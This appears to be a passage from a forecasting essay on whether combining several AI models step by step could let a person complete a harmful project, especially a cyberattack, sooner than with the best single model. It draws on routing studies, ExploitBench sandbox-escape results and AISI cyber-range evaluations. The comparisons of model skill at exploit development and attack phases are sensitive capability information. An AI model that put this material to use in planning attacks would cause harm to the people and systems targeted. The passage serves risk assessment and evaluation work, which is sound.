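| 3 | 10 | 0.82s | 4.9 months | 2.1 months |
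| 6 | 4 | 0.82s | 4.9 months | 2.1 months |
| 6 | 10 | 1.20s | 7.2 months | 3.1 months |

The gap between the combination and the best single model tends to widen with more models, because each step has more models that could be best at it, and with more steps, because any single model has more chances to be weak at one. With only one model or one step, the gap is zero.

Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI, provides a measured value for g. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that, when the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could complete.

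The spread s is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering on a scale comparable to the general index. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 has a residual of 5 points, or about four months of progress. Most residuals seen so far are smaller than 7 points, which is half a year of progress. In Lee's figures for autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra was 4 points above its overall level in mathematics and 2 below it in software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 was 3 above its overall level in software engineering. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that two earlier Claude models had mathematics scores within 1 point of their general scores. A spread of about 3 points, or 2.6 months of progress, is a reasonable guess for whole domains,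 and the last column of the table is based on it.

Individual steps are narrower than domains, so their true residuals are probably larger. A domain score averages several benchmarks and can hide a peak on one of them. But scores on single tasks are noisier, and always picking the highest one partly selects for luck. The rate g may also be wrong for a particular kind of harm. Epoch AI scales its domain scores to rise at the same pace as the general index, so they can't be used to tell whether hacking skill, for example, is improving faster than everything else. If it is, the lead would be shorter.

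Models also improve in jumps. Between November 2025 and June 2026, six models in a row set a new record on the ECI, on average 41 days apart, so a lead of 1.4 months is about one interval between records. If a new release clears every step by itself, the composite and the best single model cross the threshold on the same day. The composite could also be ahead for longer than the table suggests, if the release that lets a single model cross comes late. For a forecaster, a typical lead of one to five months is a better summary than any single row of the table.

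### When one model is far ahead

The formula assumes that the models have the same overall level. If one model pulls ahead, it is the best at more of the steps, and the composite gains less. With three models and four steps, the gap falls from 0.56s to 0.45s if one model's overall level is s above the others', and to 0.17s if it is 2s above. With a spread of 3 points, a lead of 2s is 6 points, or about five months of progress.

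OpenAI's GPT-4 once held a lead of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), it topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. The best rival released that year, Anthropic's Claude Instant, scored about 5 points lower, when the frontier was rising by only 6 points a year. A forecaster in 2023 would have missed little by watching only GPT-4.

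The leaders have been closer together since then. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, so they were separated by about four months of progress. In Epoch AI's data up to the end of July 2026, the top four models were within 1.5 points of each other, though each score was uncertain by about 3 points either way. Two of the four came from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, and the best model from any other company was 5 points behind the leader. Counting every model on the market would therefore overstate M, and two or three is more realistic for the hardest steps.

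### Residuals that are not independent

Models from one company tend to share strengths, so a second model from the same developer adds less than the formula assumes. Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. If all models shared half the variance in residuals on each step, the spread between them would shrink to 0.71s, and the gap for three models and four steps would fall to about 0.39s. The gap would probably fall further, because a step on which every model is weak is also a bottleneck for the composite.

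Residuals can also be correlated across the steps of a chain. The Claude models' advantage in software engineering has lasted through most generations. If every step of a project were a software problem, a model with that advantage might lead on all of them, and the composite would gain almost nothing, even though the same model was behind in mathematics. The composite gains more on a project that draws on very different skills, such as writing software, reading images and designing experiments.

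Negative correlation instead makes the lead larger than the table shows. If each developer improves a different skill at the expense of others, each model is more likely to be weak where another is strong, as in the three-model example.

### A step that no model can do

If the three-model example had a fifth step that every model completed only 5% of the time, each model's chance of completing the whole chain would fall to 1.5% and the composite's to 2.9%. The composite would still be almost twice as likely to succeed, but its chance would be far below a 50% threshold. Under the weakest-step rule, it would lose even this relative advantage, because the single models and the composite would all score 0.05.

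The lead-time formula leaves this out because it treats all steps as equally hard. When one step is much harder than the rest, the date depends almost entirely on when the first model can do that step, so K is effectively 1 and the lead is close to zero. Only steps about as hard as the hardest one should count toward K, so a forecaster who enters ten steps because a framework lists ten will overestimate the lead.

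A person's own skill can remove such a bottleneck. The simplest way to include it is to add the person as another row in the table. If an expert completes the fifth step 90% of the time, each model's chance with the expert's help rises to 27.2% and the composite's to 52.5%, so combining models matters again.

Human skill can also make a second model unnecessary. In the original four-step example, suppose the person can do steps 2 and 4 with a 90% chance of success on each. With Model A alone, this person succeeds 58.3% of the time, which is already over the threshold. Adding Models B and C raises the figure to 65.6%. The composite therefore matters most for people who can do the step that stops every model but not the steps on which the models differ. A novice may still fail at that step even with all the models, and a broadly skilled expert may need only one.

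### Steps that affect each other

Multiplying separate test scores can give the wrong success rate for a single model as well as for the composite. Suppose a model faces equal numbers of easy and hard targets. It completes every step against easy targets and half of the steps against hard ones. Its average score is 0.75 at each of four steps, and the product of the averages is 32%. But it completes all four steps every time against easy targets and 6% of the time against hard ones, so its true success rate is 53%. A forecaster who multiplied the averages would place this model below a 50% threshold that it had already passed.

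Research on long tasks shows how hard it is to determine whether steps are independent. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an AI agent (a model that works through a task by taking actions) has a constant, independent chance of failing at each small subtask, which would explain why success rates fall as tasks get longer. Ord later concluded instead that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual data are not enough to determine how the failure rate changes within a task. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, a constant failure rate within each task can produce a curve that seems to show a declining one. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs suggests either that the rate rises for five leading models or that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty.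 Telling these apart would require experiments that vary the length of the same task.

An error at one step of the chain can also affect later steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using a Claude model to read and label each run. The typical fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the typical gap between a fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. A model's score at step 4 usually comes from a test with clean inputs, so it may overstate how well the model would do in a chain where step 1 contains an unnoticed error.

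This can change which model is best for a step. The highest scorer on an isolated test may do worse than another model continuing its own work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds a related effect in a model of firms that divide a sequence of steps between people and AI. A person has to check the output each time AI hands it over, so a firm may leave a step with AI, even if a human would do it better, to avoid another check. The inequality still holds for a table of fixed scores, but when scores depend on who did the previous step, picking the top scorer in each column no longer guarantees the best result.

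### Why the composite is not an upper limit

The composite frontier gives each step to one model and allows it one attempt. If the person can check the result, a second model can try when the first fails. Suppose two models have independent chances of 0.6 and 0.7 of succeeding at a step. Both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.88, compared with 0.7 under the composite frontier.

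This violates Kremer's assumption that quantity cannot replace quality. Two mediocre chefs can replace a good one if someone can taste each dish before serving it and throw away the bad ones.

Engineers call this redundancy. A classical result by Barlow and Proschan is that giving each component of a machine its own backup is at least as good as keeping a second complete machine. Kuiti, Hazra and Finkelstein (2017), in *On Component Redundancy Versus System Redundancy for a k-out-of-n System*, extend this result to a different way of comparing lifetimes and include backups that start only after the original part fails. Their proof goes through the possible combinations of working and broken parts. Whenever the arrangement with complete spare machines works, the arrangement with spare parts works too. The arrangement with spare parts can also work when the other fails, unless the machine needs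 only one working component, in which case the two are equally good.

The three-model example shows how much checking and repetition can add if all failures are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance of completing the chain |
|---|---|
| One model, one attempt | 30.2% |
| Composite frontier, one attempt at each step | 58.3% |
| All three models each attempt the whole chain | 66.1% |
| Model A alone, up to two attempts at each step | 72.6% |
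| All three models attempt each step | 95.1% |

With a second attempt at each step, Model A passes the 50% threshold on its own and does better than the composite. A threshold stated as a success rate is incomplete unless it also specifies how many attempts the person gets and whether they can recognise a success.

The figures in the last three rows are probably too high, because repeated attempts are far from independent. Zhao cites an analysis of runs collected by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. When a model attempted the same task several times, all the results agreed in 83% of cases, whereas independent runs would have agreed in about 60%. On many tasks, a given model almost always succeeds or almost always fails, so a second attempt changes little. Switching to a different model should help more than rerunning the same one, though errors that the models share limit this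 benefit too.

In the 0.6 and 0.7 example, the combined chance of success ranges from 70% to 100%, depending on how much the two models' failures overlap. The composite's figure is the lowest of these, 70%, so the composite frontier is a minimum for someone who can check each result and freely try again.

Many projects do not allow this. A failed attempt may alert a defender or use up scarce material, and some results can't be checked until the project is over. Current AI systems are also unreliable at checking their own work. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample excludes runs that an agent rescued by noticing a mistake, so it can't show how often checking works. Still, the results suggest that the gain from trying several models depends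 heavily on whether the person, or an automatic test, can tell good results from bad ones.

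## How much is gained by choosing the best model for each task?

The lead times in the previous section depend on an assumed spread between models. Research on *routing* offers measurements to check that assumption against, though only on harmless tasks. A *router* is a program that chooses which of several models answers a request. Companies use routers mainly to save money, by sending easy requests to cheap models. To test a router, researchers have every model answer every question, and the tables of right and wrong answers show how much a combination could gain over the best single model.

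### Choosing by task and choosing by question

The upper limit in these studies is the score of an *oracle*, an imaginary selector that picks the best model in hindsight. A per-task oracle picks one model for each type of task, such as mathematics or coding, and uses it for every question of that type. A per-question oracle picks a model for each question separately, so it gets a question right whenever at least one model does.

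Suppose two models take a test with ten mathematics questions and ten coding questions. Model A answers 8 mathematics questions and 5 coding questions correctly, and Model B answers 6 and 7, so each scores 13 out of 20. The per-task oracle uses A for mathematics and B for coding, and scores 15. The per-question oracle can score higher if each model solves some questions that the other misses. If B solves one of the two mathematics questions that A misses, and A solves two of the three coding questions that B misses, the per-question oracle scores 9 + 9 = 18.

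The per-task oracle corresponds to the composite frontier, with task types in place of project steps, and for the same reason it can never score below the best single model. The per-question oracle is instead closer to the earlier case in which several models attempt each step and someone checks the results. Nobody can be sure in advance which model will get a particular question right, so a person could match this oracle only by having every model try and then recognising the correct answer.

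### What choosing by task adds

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, tested 33 models on 21 sets of test questions. They divided the models into 20 small, openly available ones and 13 flagship ones from eight providers, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, use the small-model results as a reference point for the field. The table gives the average percentage score for both groups.

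| Way of choosing a model | 20 small models, 15 datasets | 13 flagship models, 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 48.79 | 53.45 |
| Best single model | 68.01 | 65.96 |
| Best router | 71.94 | 68.58 |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.10 | 69.16 |
| Best model for each question | 91.64 | 85.66 |

Choosing the best model for each dataset adds 5.1 points for the small models and 3.2 for the flagships. Mistaking the per-question oracle for the composite frontier would inflate these gains to about 24 and 20 points, partly because the oracle counts lucky guesses. On a four-option test of graduate-level science, the best small model scored 59% and the per-question oracle 97%. If all 20 models had guessed at random, the oracle would have scored 99.7%, because at least one model would have been right on almost every question.

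The per-dataset figures are also slightly too high, because Li and colleagues picked each dataset's best model using the same scores they then reported. The researchers tested the routers more fairly, training them on 70% of the questions and scoring them on the other 30%. Avengers, the best router for the small models, sorts questions into 64 groups by similarity and gives each group to the model that did best on the training questions in it. It gained 3.9 points over the best single model, about three-quarters of the per-dataset gain. A version of the same router gained 2.6 points with the flagship models.

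The flagship models' combined gain comes from three of the ten datasets, because GPT-5 had the highest flagship score on the other seven. SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software, accounts for 58% of that gain. Claude Sonnet 4 led there with 35.3% against GPT-5's 16.7%. GPT-5's score looks oddly low beside its 85.7% on another coding test, so the way the researchers ran SWE-Bench may explain part of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro led by 6 to 7 points on a test of factual recall and a test of following instructions. Qwen3-8B was the best small model overall, but it trailed an older coding model from the same company by 15 and 21 points on two tests of writing short programs. Those two tests account for about three-fifths of the small models' gain.

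When a project is a chain of steps, this concentration of the gain matters more than its average size. Suppose the ten flagship datasets were the steps of a project, and a model had to answer one random question from each. If the chances are independent, GPT-5 would answer all ten correctly 0.5% of the time and the combination 1.3% of the time, or 2.6 times as often. An average gain of 3.2 points makes this much difference because most of it falls on SWE-Bench, GPT-5's weakest step. Without that step, the combination would be only 1.2 times as likely to succeed. The gain for a harmful project therefore depends on whether it includes a step at which the best overall model is unusually weak and another model is not, and an average from a routing study can't show that.

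### Systems that combine several developers' models

In the flagship group, the best router, a working system that combines competing companies' models, scored 68.58, compared with 65.96 for GPT-5, its best member. More models would probably not have helped much, since the per-dataset choice uses only three of the 13, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the small-model group, Li and colleagues found that even the per-question oracle gains little from more models once the pool reaches a moderate size, and that a few well-chosen models can beat a larger random selection.

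A combination can also do worse than its best member. Li and colleagues tested the automatic router of OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. The router averaged 49.7, far below GPT-5 and even below a random choice among the 13 flagship models. It could have chosen GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its pool also contained many older and cheaper models, and it evidently chose those too often.

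*LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) reports a similar gain of about 3 points for a router choosing among 11 models from the GPT-4 era. The router scored 84.3%, compared with 81.2% for GPT-4 alone and 94.5% for an oracle that always picks the best model for each question. All three figures are raised by the exclusion of questions that no model solved. The larger benefit was the router's lower cost, about a third of GPT-4's.

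### A test on which task type explains most of the gap

Task type at first appears to play a much bigger role in a study of newer models. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Janghoon Lee (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 294 questions. The questions covered seven task types in English, Korean and Hindi, with 14 questions for each combination of type and language.

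The best single model answered 249 questions correctly, the per-task oracle 268 and the per-question oracle 280. Choosing by task type therefore added 19 correct answers, closing 61% of the 31-question gap between the best single model and the per-question oracle. In *LLMRouterBench*, the same kind of choice closed only 22% of the gap for small models and 16% for flagship models.

The two studies disagree less than these percentages suggest. The table expresses the results in percentage points.

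| Study and models | Gain from choosing by task | Further gain from choosing by question |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, small models | 5.1 | 18.5 |
| Li and colleagues, flagship models | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| Lee, 14 models | 6.5 | 4.1 |

The gains from choosing by task are fairly similar, but the gains that remained after that choice differ greatly. Little remained in Lee's test because it was easy for the models, the best of which answered 85% of the questions correctly. Lucky guesses also added less to the per-question score because only one of Lee's seven task types was multiple choice.

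Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show directly in *The Routing Plateau* how much question difficulty matters. On five benchmarks, their best routers scored 11 to 30 points below the per-question oracle. When they kept only the questions that at least half of the models could answer, the routers scored 3 to 6 points below it. Lee's title is accurate for tests where models make few mistakes, but on harder tests most of the gap lies within task types. For the composite frontier, the gain in points is the more useful number.

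Lee also reports results for a fixed table that assigns one model to each task type in each language, using seven models from five companies. When an answer counted as correct only if the model got it right in two separate runs, the table scored 262, compared with 245 for Claude Opus 5, the best single model under that rule. The table also cost less than half as much to run. The gain of 17 questions is probably an overestimate, because Lee chose the table's entries using the same 294 questions on which it was scored.

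### Why routers stay far below the per-question oracle

If a better router could get close to the per-question oracle, the composite frontier would seriously understate what a combination of models can do. Lu and colleagues tested 21 routing methods that were either published between 2023 and 2026 or used as standard baselines. The best configurations fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short of the oracle, depending on the benchmark. The five best methods on each benchmark differed by only 0.22 points on average. One of the simplest methods, which picks the model that did best on the most similar questions in its training data, was among the leaders on every benchmark.

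Lu and colleagues' explanation is that routers learn which models are strong in general, but not which will succeed on a particular question. They call a question hard if only a few of the available models can answer it. Hard questions made up 9–43% of each benchmark and accounted for 53–81% of routers' shortfall from the oracle. Routers chose the model with the best overall record about as often on hard questions as on other questions, although correct answers to the hard ones were spread more evenly across the models. Two good routers might choose different models for as many as 70% of the questions and still have nearly equal total scores, because each won about as often as the other.

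The researchers increased the training data more than tenfold, to about 302,000 questions, used a larger program to represent each question's text, and retrained it for routing. Together, these changes raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average, leaving the routers 13.3 points below the oracle. Lu and colleagues suggest that a router may need the beginning of each model's attempt as input before choosing a model.

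Shihab and colleagues caution that a better router may exist even when one fails, since the failure shows only that one method did not find the pattern. They distinguish what someone could gain by knowing every result in advance from what they could gain by knowing only a *signal*, such as the text of the question. If the signal is only the type of task, the best possible chooser is the per-task oracle. The composite frontier is therefore the most a person can achieve knowing only which step they are working on and how well each model usually does on it.

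In their own experiment, they tested eight small models on four datasets and used the best model for each dataset as the baseline, so the baseline already included the gain from choosing by task. The per-question oracle scored 9.7 to 30.7 points above that baseline, but the strongest router that chose a model before seeing any answers added only 1.4 to 2.6 points. Someone who has already picked the best model for each type of task has little more to gain from current routers.

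Checking the models' answers is more promising where a reliable check exists. On SWE-Bench, the per-question oracle for the flagship models scored 66.0%, compared with 35.3% for the best single model. Someone with good automatic tests for the software could approach 66.0% by having all 13 models try each repair, though giving one model 13 attempts would also produce some of the gain. Without such tests, the gain can be small. Shihab and colleagues had a program choose among all the candidate models' answers on a science test. It scored 89.3%, compared with 87.3% for the best single model and 97.0% for the oracle.

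### How luck inflates the highest score

When a forecaster takes the highest score at each step, the result tends to overstate ability, because the model with the highest score is more likely than the others to have been lucky. This *selection bias* arises even if every individual score is a fair estimate.

Suppose three models are equally good and each has a true success rate of 0.6 on a step. A test of 50 independent questions gives a score with a standard deviation of:

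√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069

The highest of three independent, normally distributed scores lies on average 0.85 standard deviations above the true value. The expected best score is therefore 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.069, or about 0.66. Over four such steps, the composite's apparent chance of success is 18.8%, which is about 45% higher than its true chance of 0.6⁴, or 13.0%.

The best single model's score is also inflated, but by less. If the forecaster multiplies each model's own four scores and takes the highest product, the expected result is about 15.6%. The composite then seems to score about a fifth higher than the best single model, although no model is better than another at anything.

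More questions reduce the problem and more models make it worse. The next table keeps the true success rate at 0.6.

| Models | Questions per step | Expected highest score | Overstatement over four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 0.66 | 45% |
| 3 | 200 | 0.63 | 21% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.61 | 9% |
| 10 | 50 | 0.71 | about 90% |

Picking the highest score at each step overstates ability most when the models are equally good. If one model is far better than the others at a step, it will almost always get the highest score, and that score will be nearly unbiased. But the closely matched models that should gain most from being combined are also the hardest to tell apart by testing, so a lucky score can be mistaken for a specialism.

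The same arithmetic casts doubt on part of Lee's result. Lee chose the best of 14 models for each of seven task types, with 42 questions per type, and measured a gain of 19 questions over the best single model. If the 14 models were equally good, each answering 85% of such questions correctly with independent errors, choosing by task type would still appear to gain about 15 questions by luck alone.

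All 14 real models failed on the same 14 questions, so their errors were far from independent, which reduces the inflation. But the 42 questions for each task type were only 14 different questions in three languages, which increases it. Lee acknowledges that the test had no separate questions for checking the choices, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain is real. The gains of 2.6 and 3.9 points from *LLMRouterBench* are better evidence, because Li and colleagues measured them on questions that the routers had not learned from.

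### Correcting for luck

The most direct remedy is to choose the models on one set of questions and score them on another. In the three-model example, the winner on the first 50 questions would average 0.60, its true success rate, on 50 new ones. Holding back questions leaves fewer for choosing, so the tester is more likely to pick the wrong model when one really is better. To use all the data, a tester can divide the questions into five parts, choose the models on four of them, score them on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for scoring once.

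Repeated runs correct for a different kind of luck, the random variation between runs. Lee ran the whole test twice with identical settings, and 5.4% of the results changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Claude Opus 5 scored 249 in one run and 252 in the other. Across ten reasonable ways of scoring the results, five different models came first. Counting only the answers that were right in both runs removes some of the random variation, but a model that happens to suit the chosen questions will suit them in both runs, so a tester needs new questions to correct for that.

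However, run-to-run luck doesn't explain the large gap to the per-question oracle. Lu and colleagues had nine models answer each of 5,000 questions ten times, and counted a model as correct only if most of its ten answers were right. This lowered the oracle's score only slightly, from 82.7% to 81.7%.

If no new questions are available, a forecaster can use *shrinkage*, which moves each model's score towards the average of all the models:

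adjusted score = average + w × (score − average)

The weight w is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between models rather than from the limited number of questions. Suppose the models' true success rates have a standard deviation of 0.04. With the test noise of 0.069 from the example, w is 0.04² / (0.04² + 0.069²), or about 0.25. A top score of 0.66 in a group that averages 0.60 then becomes about 0.615. If the scores differ no more than chance would produce, w is zero and the forecaster should treat the models as equal. To set w, the forecaster has to estimate the real differences. Scores from only three models on one step are too few to do this well, but data from other steps or earlier tests can help.

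Shihab and colleagues instead widen the margin of error to allow for the choice of the best model. They calculate a range of plausible scores for the per-question oracle and for each model, making the ranges wide enough that all of them are likely to contain the true scores at once. The lowest plausible gap is the lower end of the oracle's range minus the highest upper end among the models' ranges. On the science test, the gap between the best of eight models and the oracle was 9.7 points. The usual method gives a range of 6.6 to 13.6 points for this gap, but allowing for the choice of the best model widens it to 1.6 to 18.1 points.

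Selection bias makes the measured gap for the per-question oracle too small on average, because luck inflates the best single model's score but not the oracle's. The measured gap for the per-task oracle is usually too large, because the tester picks a winner many times on small sets of questions.

Shihab and colleagues also applied the wider ranges to 11 ways of choosing a model, including the eight single models and three routers. On all four datasets, the range for the best method's gain over the best single model included zero. Each dataset had only 200 to 300 questions, too few to establish the gains of 1 to 3 points that the routers seemed to achieve. A forecaster who measures a similar composite advantage on a few dozen questions per step cannot distinguish it from chance.

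## Do different models lead on the steps of real threat chains?

The gains in routing studies came mostly from a few tests on which the best overall model was unusually weak. To find out whether threat chains contain steps where the best overall model is similarly weak, testers would have to give several models the same test for each step, under the same conditions. Public evaluations of hacking skills come closest to this.

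### Which phases of an attack cost the most

Google DeepMind's March 2025 framework starts from attacks instead of models. Rodriguez and colleagues chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and malware, using more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and incident data from Google's threat intelligence staff and its security company Mandiant. They then looked for the phases that cost attackers most, because they expect AI to do the most harm by making expensive phases cheap.

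To estimate these costs, ten security experts at Google reviewed 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards. They judged how many working days and how much money a Google expert of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (out of 13) | Average share of cost |
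|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

One very expensive attack, the 2020 SolarWinds intrusion, raises the figure for actions on objectives. Without it, that phase's share falls to 11%.

The middle column adds up to 34 bottlenecks, or 2.6 per attack. The lead-time formula should count only steps about as hard as the hardest one, so a typical cyberattack has two or three steps that count, not seven. With three equally good models, the composite would lead the best single model by 0.72s if there were seven equally hard steps, but by only 0.31s to 0.46s if there were two or three, where s is the spread of the residuals. If s is 2.6 months of progress, the lead shrinks from 1.9 months to about one month.

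However, the experts estimated costs for people, and a model could still fail at a phase that costs people little. The framework therefore also includes 50 unpublished hacking exercises, from the company Pattern Labs, that test the bottleneck skills. Rodriguez and colleagues tested only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of them. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and 30% on developing malware, but 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. These figures are rough because there were so few exercises for each skill, but they suggest that the model's abilities are uneven across the steps of an attack. A test of one model can't show whether a second would have had a different profile.

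### Nine models on one ladder

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) compared nine models on successive stages of turning a known software flaw into a working exploit, which is one part of an attack. It used 41 flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gave each model the patch for each flaw. An automatic grader recorded which of five tiers of progress the model reached. Each model had three runs per flaw, and a tier counted if the model reached it in any of them.

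All nine models were public except Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The table gives the number of flaws on which a model reached each tier, for Mythos Preview and three of the public models.

| | Reach the flawed code | Trigger the flaw | Gain control inside the sandbox | Get outside the sandbox | Run own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
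| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest of the eight public models | 41 | 27 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |

(The sandbox is a barrier that keeps a fault in V8 from affecting the rest of the browser.)

Among the public models, the lead changes twice as the tiers go up. Lee and Brumley write that different models win different tiers across the whole panel, but their counts show this only for the public models. Mythos Preview leads on every tier above the first, so for someone with access to it, the composite frontier is the same as the best single model.

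The counts allow a rough estimate of the composite for someone limited to the public models. The estimate uses how often a model that has reached one tier goes on to reach the next, because each count shows only how far a model got by itself from the beginning. The best public rates are 27 out of 41 for triggering the flaw, 16 out of 23 for gaining control inside the sandbox, and 2 out of 13 for getting outside it. Multiplying these rates suggests that a combination would gain control inside the sandbox on about 19 of the 41 flaws, compared with 16 for the best single public model. It would get outside the sandbox on about 3, compared with 2, and would still never run its own code, because no public model did so in this round.

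Even this small gain may be too high. It assumes that handoffs between models lose nothing, and that a model's rate on the flaws it triggered would hold for flaws that only another model could trigger, which are probably harder for it. The change of leader may also be due to chance, since a lead of 16 to 13 is about as large as the chance variation in one such count.

Whether the leader changes from tier to tier also depends on the test conditions. In a second round, the testing program sent the models reminders during the run, for example to submit unfinished work for grading. GPT-5.5's count of flaws for control inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 16 to 8, partly because technical failures cut more of its runs short. With reminders, GPT-5.5 led or tied for the lead among public models on every tier. By the same calculation as before, a combination of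 models would then be only slightly ahead of GPT-5.5, with about 23 flaws to its 22 for control inside the sandbox and about 2 to its 1 for getting outside it. Gaps of one flaw are too small to distinguish from chance.

By July 2026 Mythos Preview was no longer the only model at this level. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the most capable American models ran their own code on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In August, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with equal scores of about 70% on ExploitBench. Combining models is most promising when two rivals have equal totals, but equal totals don't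 show whether the models reach the same tiers on the same flaws.

### Simulated networks

AISI also tests models on whole attacks. Its *cyber ranges* are simulated computer networks with a planned series of weaknesses that a model has to exploit in order. The best-known range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table shows the results published between April and July 2026, all with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

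| Model | Average steps completed (out of 32) | Complete attacks (out of 10 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | not reported | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | not reported | 6 |
| Most capable American models, July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

The April figures come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The results for GPT-5.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are from Chinese companies and are *open-weight*, so anyone can download and run them.

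The ranking looks much like one that a general factor would produce. UK AISI and CAISI found the same order on exploit development as on the range, with the best American models first, then Kimi K3, then GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

One result hints that the lead changes along the chain. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 used slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model to reach step 7. It then kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. But its early lead was only in token use, because stronger models also got past step 7. Switching models after step 7 might have made the attack a little cheaper without taking it any further. AISI puts a full run at about $46 for GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6.

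The success of the best models also limits what a combination could add. If one model completes the chain in 7 attempts out of 10, even perfect help at every step could only raise its success rate from 70% to 100%, a relative gain of 43%.

Range results could also hide a large composite advantage among weaker models. A model has to take the steps in order, so one that stalls at step 11 is never tested on steps 12 to 32. It could be the best model at step 20 and still average 11. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI points out that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. To measure a composite, a tester would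 have to start every model from the same prepared state at each milestone and record how often it reaches the next one.

Testing each skill separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can do well on single tasks and badly on a chain of them. On a set of 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, but on the range it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. *CyScenarioBench*, a set of tests from the AI security company Irregular, was a response to the same pattern, in which models do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or recover from their own errors.

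AISI can't tell whether a stalled model lacks the skill for a particular step or can't sustain a long operation. If it lacks the skill, a specialist model could get it past that step. If it loses track of long operations, a specialist would help less, and dividing the work into shorter pieces for the same model might help just as much.

AISI has also compared models on a real system, a staging copy of its own research platform. Over two weeks, its engineers used several leading models to search for weaknesses, which they then fixed. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the models had different strengths and suited different ways of working. This is the most direct statement from any of these tests that leading models differ in ways that would let a combination outperform any one of them, but AISI gives no figures to support it. The most serious weakness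 took five linked steps to exploit, and one model found it for less than £150.

### A risk model with an unannounced composite

To estimate the probability of harm, forecasters have to turn test scores into chances of success at each step. The most detailed public attempt comes from SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's invoice fraud to espionage by a leading state. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does.

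The chance of success uses the list of 14 attacker goals, or tactics, in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers keep only the tactics whose failure would stop that kind of attack. They treat each as a success or a failure and multiply the chances:

chance of success = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

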